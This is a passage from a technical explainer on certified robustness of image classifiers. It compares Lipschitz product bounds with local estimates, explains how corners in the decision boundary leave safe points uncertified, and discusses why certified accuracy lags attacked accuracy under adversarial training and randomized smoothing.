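Networks built for certification have much tighter product bounds than ResNet-50. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-110 with LiResNet, using gradient ascent to estimate the local Lipschitz constant within an L2 distance of 0.15. The first column gives the standard deviation of the random noise added to the training images.

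| Training noise | LiResNet, local estimate | LiResNet, product bound | ResNet-110, local estimate | ResNet-110, product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 37 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.12 | 11 | 13 | 27 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1.0 | – | – | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

LiResNet's product bound is at most 1.7 times the local estimate. That factor includes both the looseness of the product bound and the difference between the network's global and local slopes.

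The GloRo network described earlier had more slack. Its product bound was only about 1.4 times the steepest slope found anywhere, but that slope was three times the average of the steepest slopes near individual test images. A proven local bound could certify many more images in such a network, if it were fast enough to compute.

### Corners in the decision boundary

A certificate can understate a network's robustness even if the Lipschitz constant is exact and the slope is the same almost everywhere. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, traced this problem to corners in the decision boundary.

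Suppose a classifier with two inputs chooses one class if max(x₁, x₂) is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the left half of the horizontal axis and the lower half of the vertical axis, which meet in a right angle at the origin. The score max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius is |max(x₁, x₂)|.

This radius is exact inside the corner. The point (−2, −1) has a certified radius of 1, and the nearest boundary point, (−2, 0), is at distance 1. Outside the corner, the radius can be smaller than the distance to the boundary. The point (1, 1) also has a certified radius of 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √2.

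The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. If the score is the maximum of d inputs, the point with every entry equal to 1 still has a certified radius of 1 but is √d from the boundary. Leino considered the cube of side ε just outside the corner. The certificate fails at radius ε everywhere inside this cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are unsafe. These unsafe points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten, so almost every point in the ten-dimensional cube is safe but uncertified.

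Networks with ReLU or MaxMin are piecewise linear, so the edge of their certified region consists of flat pieces. The points at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve, which flat pieces can only approximate. Leino proved that this limits every piecewise linear network but not Lipschitz functions in general. For any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies exactly the points that are robust at radius ε.

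A piecewise linear network can approximate the curve with many short pieces, but this takes more units. Leino tested this on two classes on either side of a right-angled boundary, with every point at least ε from it. Two hidden units are enough to represent the boundary. A network with 20 units certified more points than the two-unit network, and it took 200 units to certify nearly all of them.

The smaller networks in this experiment tended to learn a blunter corner instead of leaving many safe points uncertified. Part of the effect may therefore be lower clean accuracy, which reduces certified and attacked accuracy together and doesn't show in the gap between them. Leino also warned that training rewards a network only for rounding the edge of its certified region near training images. A safe, correctly classified test image near another corner may therefore receive no certificate.

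### Signed-distance classifiers

The ideal score for two classes is the signed distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues show that a score equals this distance near the boundary if it is smooth and has slope 1 everywhere in a region around the boundary.

The function max(x₁, x₂) has slope 1 almost everywhere, but it doesn't meet the condition because it has a kink along the diagonal. GroupSort can therefore keep a network's slope at 1 and still leave safe points near corners uncertified. Leino proposed developing smooth activations that also preserve gradient length. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because averaging over noise rounds the corners.

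LipNeXt's activation is piecewise linear, but the network already contains one curved operation, a pooling layer that takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions in the image. In the two-input example, the Euclidean norm of ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) equals the distance to the boundary for every point outside the corner. Hu and colleagues chose this pooling to keep the network 1-Lipschitz, and their published tests don't isolate its effect on certificates.

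### How much an attack can miss

Attacks are probably more reliable on networks close to the signed-distance ideal. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains networks to approximate a signed distance and notes that different attacks tend to find the same adversarial examples on them. This is expected because the gradient of a signed distance points straight at the nearest part of the boundary and never vanishes, so even a simple gradient attack is unlikely to miss an adversarial example.

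The networks in the opening table were trained differently, so this evidence applies to them only indirectly. But their training also keeps slopes moderate and margins large, so their gradients are unlikely to be hidden in the way that misled early attacks. AutoAttack also includes one method, Square, that doesn't use gradients.

Randomized smoothing also has a gap, because the usual certified radius allows for the worst possible base classifier, which switches abruptly from one class to another. A base network whose output has a limited slope can't switch that fast, and Delattre and colleagues used this to derive a larger radius. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.12, the rescaled probability Φ⁻¹(p) can change by up to 1/0.12, or 8.3, per unit of distance under the usual proof. If the base network's output has a slope of at most 4, the limit at p = 0.5 falls to about 7.0.

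On a LiResNet trained with noise, this correction moved the certified accuracy closer to the attacked accuracy. The corrected radii aren't guarantees, because Delattre and colleagues estimated the local slope at each image instead of proving a bound on it. They also acknowledged that their attack didn't target the smoothed classifier directly and probably overestimated its robustness a little. The result still suggests that part of the gap comes from what the proof leaves out.

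### Why adversarial training works without a small global constant

A large margin guarantees little by itself. Brau and colleagues showed this by plotting the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the usual test radius. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin 30 times smaller, 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance.

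Adversarial training reduces this local steepness directly. Let g(x) be the lead of the correct class over a rival. For a small L2 budget ε, the worst change lowers the lead by about ε times the length of the gradient. Training on the worst change therefore rewards a large value of

g(x) − ε‖∇g(x)‖.

Lipschitz-margin training has a similar objective, but it subtracts √2 × r × L, where r is the target radius and L bounds the slope over the whole input space. Adversarial training subtracts only the slope at the training image. In 2020, Roth and colleagues described adversarial training as a data-dependent form of norm regularisation.

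A network can lower its slope at the training images without shrinking its weights or lowering the product bound. Units with large weights can be inactive near those images, and neighbouring layers can cancel each other's scaling, as in the earlier examples.

The ResNet-110 figures show the same separation, although Delattre and colleagues trained with random noise rather than adversarial examples. The strongest noise cut the estimated local constant from 235 to 3.8, while the product bound rose from about 2 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹. For an image with a margin of 0.5, the local estimate suggests a safe distance of about 0.09, but the product bound certifies only about 3 × 10⁻¹².

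Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training can only approximate the worst change to an input, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The training loss leaves out adversarial examples that the training attack misses, and a stronger attack may find them later. Lipschitz-margin training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it can penalise a network for slopes that no input produces.

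### What adversarial training has reached

The best-known results for adversarial training use the L-infinity norm. Brau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues as the state of the art on CIFAR-10, with an attacked accuracy of 74%. Training used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The study's scaling law levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

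Subtracting a certified L2 accuracy from this 74% would be a mistake, because the two accuracies allow different changes to the image. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness levels, a change of L2 length 1.74, which is about 12 times the usual L2 radius of 36/255. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single entry by 36 levels, which the L-infinity budget forbids, so neither budget contains the other. Subtracting LipNeXt's certified 81.7% at 36/255 would even give a negative gap, as if more images could be proven robust than survive attack.

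A fair comparison would run the same attack on an adversarially trained network and a Lipschitz network, using the same L2 radius and training data. It would show how much the Lipschitz constraint lowers attacked accuracy. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy within one network, as in the opening table, measures only how much of the attacked accuracy remains unproved.

### Loose proofs or missing attacks

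The gap within one network could come from loose proofs or weak attacks. For networks built for certification, loose proofs look like the larger cause, because researchers have identified specific sources of slack. Leino and colleagues estimated that a tighter global bound alone could add about six points to the GloRo network's certified accuracy. Using local slopes or allowing for corners could add more. There is no comparable evidence that attacks on these networks miss many adversarial examples, though nobody has ruled it out.

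The global Lipschitz bounds of adversarially trained networks are usually too large to certify anything, so the only evidence for their robust accuracy is that known attacks fail. New attacks broke many earlier defences. Testing with AutoAttack makes this less likely to happen again, but can't rule it out.

Complete verifiers could determine whether a network is robust on each image, but they are far too slow for networks of this size. Until that changes, researchers can only narrow the gap for a given network by raising its certified accuracy with better bounds or lowering its attacked accuracy with better attacks. For the recipe network at 108/255, the true robust accuracy is between 53.5% and 69.6%.
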